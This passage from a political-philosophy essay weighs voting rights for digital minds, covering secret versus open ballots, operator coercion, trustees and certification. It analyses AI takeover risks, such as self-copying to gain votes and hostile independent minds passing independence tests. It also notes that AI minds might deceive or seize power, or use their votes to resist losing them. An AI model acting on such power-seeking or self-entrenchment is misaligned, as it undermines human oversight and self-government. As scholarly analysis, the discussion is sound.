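The opposing argument is that political rights for digital minds could endanger everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that digital beings with real moral standing should, it seems, have political representation. But giving each AI instance one vote, the most obvious rule, would give most power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. The paper also warns that more freedom for AI systems could speed up a gradual loss of human influence. That freedom could also make a coordinated takeover easier, because the systems would start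 from a stronger position.

Human rulers could use digital voters as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that even dictators have needed supporters who might desert them, whereas a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with new copies. The paper discusses soldiers and officials, but if the copies could vote, the regime could replace its voters the same way and keep winning elections.

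Excluding dependent minds would stop the regime's loyal copies from voting, but it would not prevent a takeover by minds with goals of their own, because those minds are the most likely to pass a test of independence. A legislature that fears both dangers would need both an independence test to keep out controlled votes and either limits on numbers or a separate safety inspection to guard against minds that are independent and hostile.

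Voting rights for digital minds probably matter more to a gradual loss of human influence than to a sudden takeover, since a system able to seize power by force would have little need to vote. Withholding rights also carries a risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that digital minds would have less reason to deceive people or try to seize power if they could pursue their goals openly and live in better conditions.

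Bradley and Saad are generally sceptical of claims that someone like Emma has to suffer for the greater good, since people have often justified atrocities against outsiders that way. That is a good reason to demand evidence before excluding a particular group of minds for safety. It is a weaker objection to admitting them slowly, because a hundred million new voters could outvote a country of fifty million at their first election, while a thousand could hardly threaten it.

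### Mill's case for open voting

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, John Stuart Mill argued that voters hold the vote in trust for the public, because a vote is power over other people and nobody has a moral right to such power. They should therefore vote as jurors give a verdict, without regard to personal advantage. In a passage that Uhrenfeldt quotes, Mill concluded that voters should perform this duty "under the eye and criticism of the public". He feared that secrecy would encourage them to think of the vote as theirs to use for their own benefit.

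Mill accepted that secrecy was right where a few people had power over the voters. For example, he thought the arguments for a secret ballot were irresistible in the late Roman Republic, where the rich were becoming more tyrannical and the people poorer and more dependent. In 1861 he wrote that coercion by landlords, employers and customers had been the main evil in British elections thirty years earlier, but that voters' own selfishness had since become the greater danger. Parliament evidently disagreed and introduced the secret ballot eleven years later.

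By Mill's test, digital minds should vote in secret wherever secrecy is possible, because an operator has far more power over them than any Roman senator had over a citizen. The test gives less guidance where secrecy is impossible, because Mill was comparing a secret vote with a public one, while a digital mind may have to choose between a vote that only its operator sees and one that everybody sees.

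Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the case for open voting in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990). A single vote almost never decides an election, so a person who votes in secret has little reason to think hard about her choice. If others can see her vote and ask about it, she has a reason to vote in a way she can defend. Brennan and Pettit admitted that bribery and intimidation weakened the argument, but thought that many modern societies could avoid both without secrecy.

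The argument for open voting relies on voters caring what the public thinks of them. Suppose a digital mind values public approval for an honest vote at 50, and voting its own preference at 10. It would then lose 60 by obeying its operator. But if it values its existence at 1,000,000, and the operator can see the vote and will certainly delete it for disobeying, public approval makes no practical difference. Pettit's own account of domination is another reason to doubt that open voting suits a mind whose operator has unchecked power over it.

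### Lever's reply

Annabelle Lever defends secret voting even where nobody would threaten or bribe the voters. According to Uhrenfeldt, her argument starts from the difference between citizens and legislators. A legislator votes on her constituents' authority, so they need to know what she does in their name. A citizen has a vote just by being a citizen, so it should not depend on anyone's approval or on whether she is rich, educated or virtuous. The secret ballot expresses this equality because it registers the vote and conceals everything about the voter.

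Daniel Sturgis objects that citizens exercise the same authority as politicians when they vote, and should answer for it in the same way. But legislators vote openly so that voters can remove the ones who vote badly. Nobody is supposed to be able to take away a citizen's vote because they dislike how she used it, so voting openly would expose her to informal punishment without serving the same purpose.

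Lever's argument counts strongly against making digital minds vote openly while humans vote in secret, because such a rule would treat digital citizens as people who need the public's approval. However, a mind whose operator sees its vote already needs the operator's approval. Since hiding the vote from the public does not change that, a secret ballot would express an equality that this mind doesn't have.

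### When the operator already sees the vote

Publishing the votes of such minds would have some practical benefits. If 9,990 of an operator's 10,000 minds voted for the same candidate, everyone would know. A mind could also check the published record to see whether its operator had cast a ballot in its name, if the operator let it read the record and complain.

Publishing votes would also make crude reprisals easier to detect, because investigators could compare what happened to the operator's supporters and opponents without putting decoys at risk. But as with decoys, investigators would probably miss the very small differences that can still frighten a mind with much to lose.

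The benefits of open voting shrink as the operator's control improves. If every mind obeys, the operator has no dissenters to punish, so there are no reprisals to find. If 10,000 minds all vote the same way, the public can't tell whether they were frightened, designed to agree or persuaded by a good argument.

Publishing votes also lets people other than the operator pressure minds to vote a certain way. Minds whose operator can read their votes but never punishes them would lose the most. They may vote fairly freely while only the operator can see their votes, but once the votes are public, a hostile customer, a rival company or a government could punish them. Minds with a harsh operator would lose less, because they were already voting as it wanted.

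A vote can be open to some people without being open to everyone. Uhrenfeldt describes how the political theorist Jon Elster distinguishes publicity inside a group from publicity outside it, as when jurors reveal their votes only to each other. Similarly, an election court could see how each digital mind had voted and compare this with the operator's deletion records, while the public saw only a total for each operator. This would provide most of the evidence of reprisals while adding only one new party that might abuse the information. The totals would still expose individual votes if all or nearly all of an operator's minds voted the same way.

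Even this limited openness makes sense only where secrecy has already failed. If an independent host could hide the votes from the operator, giving them to a court would add a needless risk, and separate totals would reveal information to the operator that pooled totals hide.

### Trustees, delegates and conditional votes

Legislators could also choose something between full exclusion and an ordinary vote. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the New York University philosopher distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a political system must consider, from participants, who help make its decisions. Ordinary adult humans are both. A digital mind could begin as a stakeholder and become a participant later.

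| Arrangement | Who decides how to use the vote or voice | Who could abuse the arrangement | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Nobody | Operators that keep opponents dependent, or a majority that fears being outvoted | Legally yes, but the excluded have no votes with which to demand it |
| Open voting | The mind, while others watch | The operator and any other patron | Later votes could be secret, but published ones stay known |
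| Trustee | The trustee | Whoever appoints, bribes or threatens the trustee | A new trustee can take over, but past votes stand |
| Representation without a vote | A delegate, who can only speak | Legislators who ignore the delegate | Easily, since no result depends on it |
| Conditional vote | The mind, once an authority certifies its independence | A government that controls the authority | A refusal can be reconsidered, but withdrawing votes later is harder |

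A trustee would vote on a mind's behalf, as a guardian manages a child's property. The operator can't be the trustee, although it would be if we accepted Petty's claim that masters represented their servants. The minds can't safely choose the trustee either, since the operator would control that choice too. If one independent trustee voted for 100,000 minds, a briber would have to corrupt only one person. Choosing 1,000 trustees by lot, with 100 minds each, would make bribery much harder. The trustees should vote openly. Lever's defence of secrecy doesn't cover them, because they use a power that belongs to someone else.

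Even an honest trustee would have to decide what was good for a mind whose creator had chosen its wants. If a mind enjoyed being restarted every night, for example, two conscientious trustees could disagree about whether to vote against a law that limits restarts, and the mind could not overrule either of them.

Representation without a vote carries the least risk. Puerto Rico's elected resident commissioner can speak and introduce bills in the US House of Representatives but cannot vote on the final passage of any bill. A similar delegate for digital minds could report mistreatment and question ministers. A corrupt delegate could mislead legislators but could not decide an election. However, legislators could ignore an honest delegate indefinitely because the delegate has no vote, so this arrangement is hard to defend as more than a first step.

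Another compromise would give a fraction of a vote to minds whose independence is in doubt. Sebo asks whether beings that seem less likely to matter morally should count for less, and worries that humans and AI systems would each rank their own kind higher. Fractional votes would not work well for doubts about independence, because with half a vote each, 1,000 controlled minds would still give their operator 500 votes, and 1,000 free minds would lose half their say.

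Under a conditional vote, a mind could vote once an authority had certified that it could do so independently. This option comes closest to Kant's demand that dependent people be able to leave the passive class, but it also lets the authority choose the electorate. Registrars in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens off the roll for decades, often by asking them harder questions than they asked white applicants. An official who interviewed digital minds about their political judgement could exclude them in the same way.

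It would be safer to certify the conditions in which a mind votes than to examine its opinions or intelligence. The authority would check who controlled the hardware and whether the operator had met its legal duties, and it would reach the same decision for every mind in the same conditions. This would partly answer Lever's objection, because no citizen would have to prove personal merit. But certification would not reveal whether a creator had designed the minds to agree with their creator.

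The authority would also need a rule for coercion that it discovers after the vote. If it threw out every ballot from the operator's hardware, operators could silence minds that opposed them. For example, an operator whose minds would vote 600 to 400 against its candidate could threaten them, deliberately get caught, and spare its candidate a net loss of 200 votes. The law should instead punish the operator and let the minds vote again on independent hardware, even if that delays the result.

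Because newly enfranchised minds could use their votes to resist losing the right to vote, a cautious legislature might certify a few small groups first, perhaps for local elections. It would also have to keep exclusion from becoming permanent, perhaps by having each group's exclusion expire after a fixed number of years unless the authority published evidence that the operator still controlled the group's votes. The law would require operators to allow inspection. If one refused, the authority could move its minds to a public host so that the refusal would not keep them off the roll.
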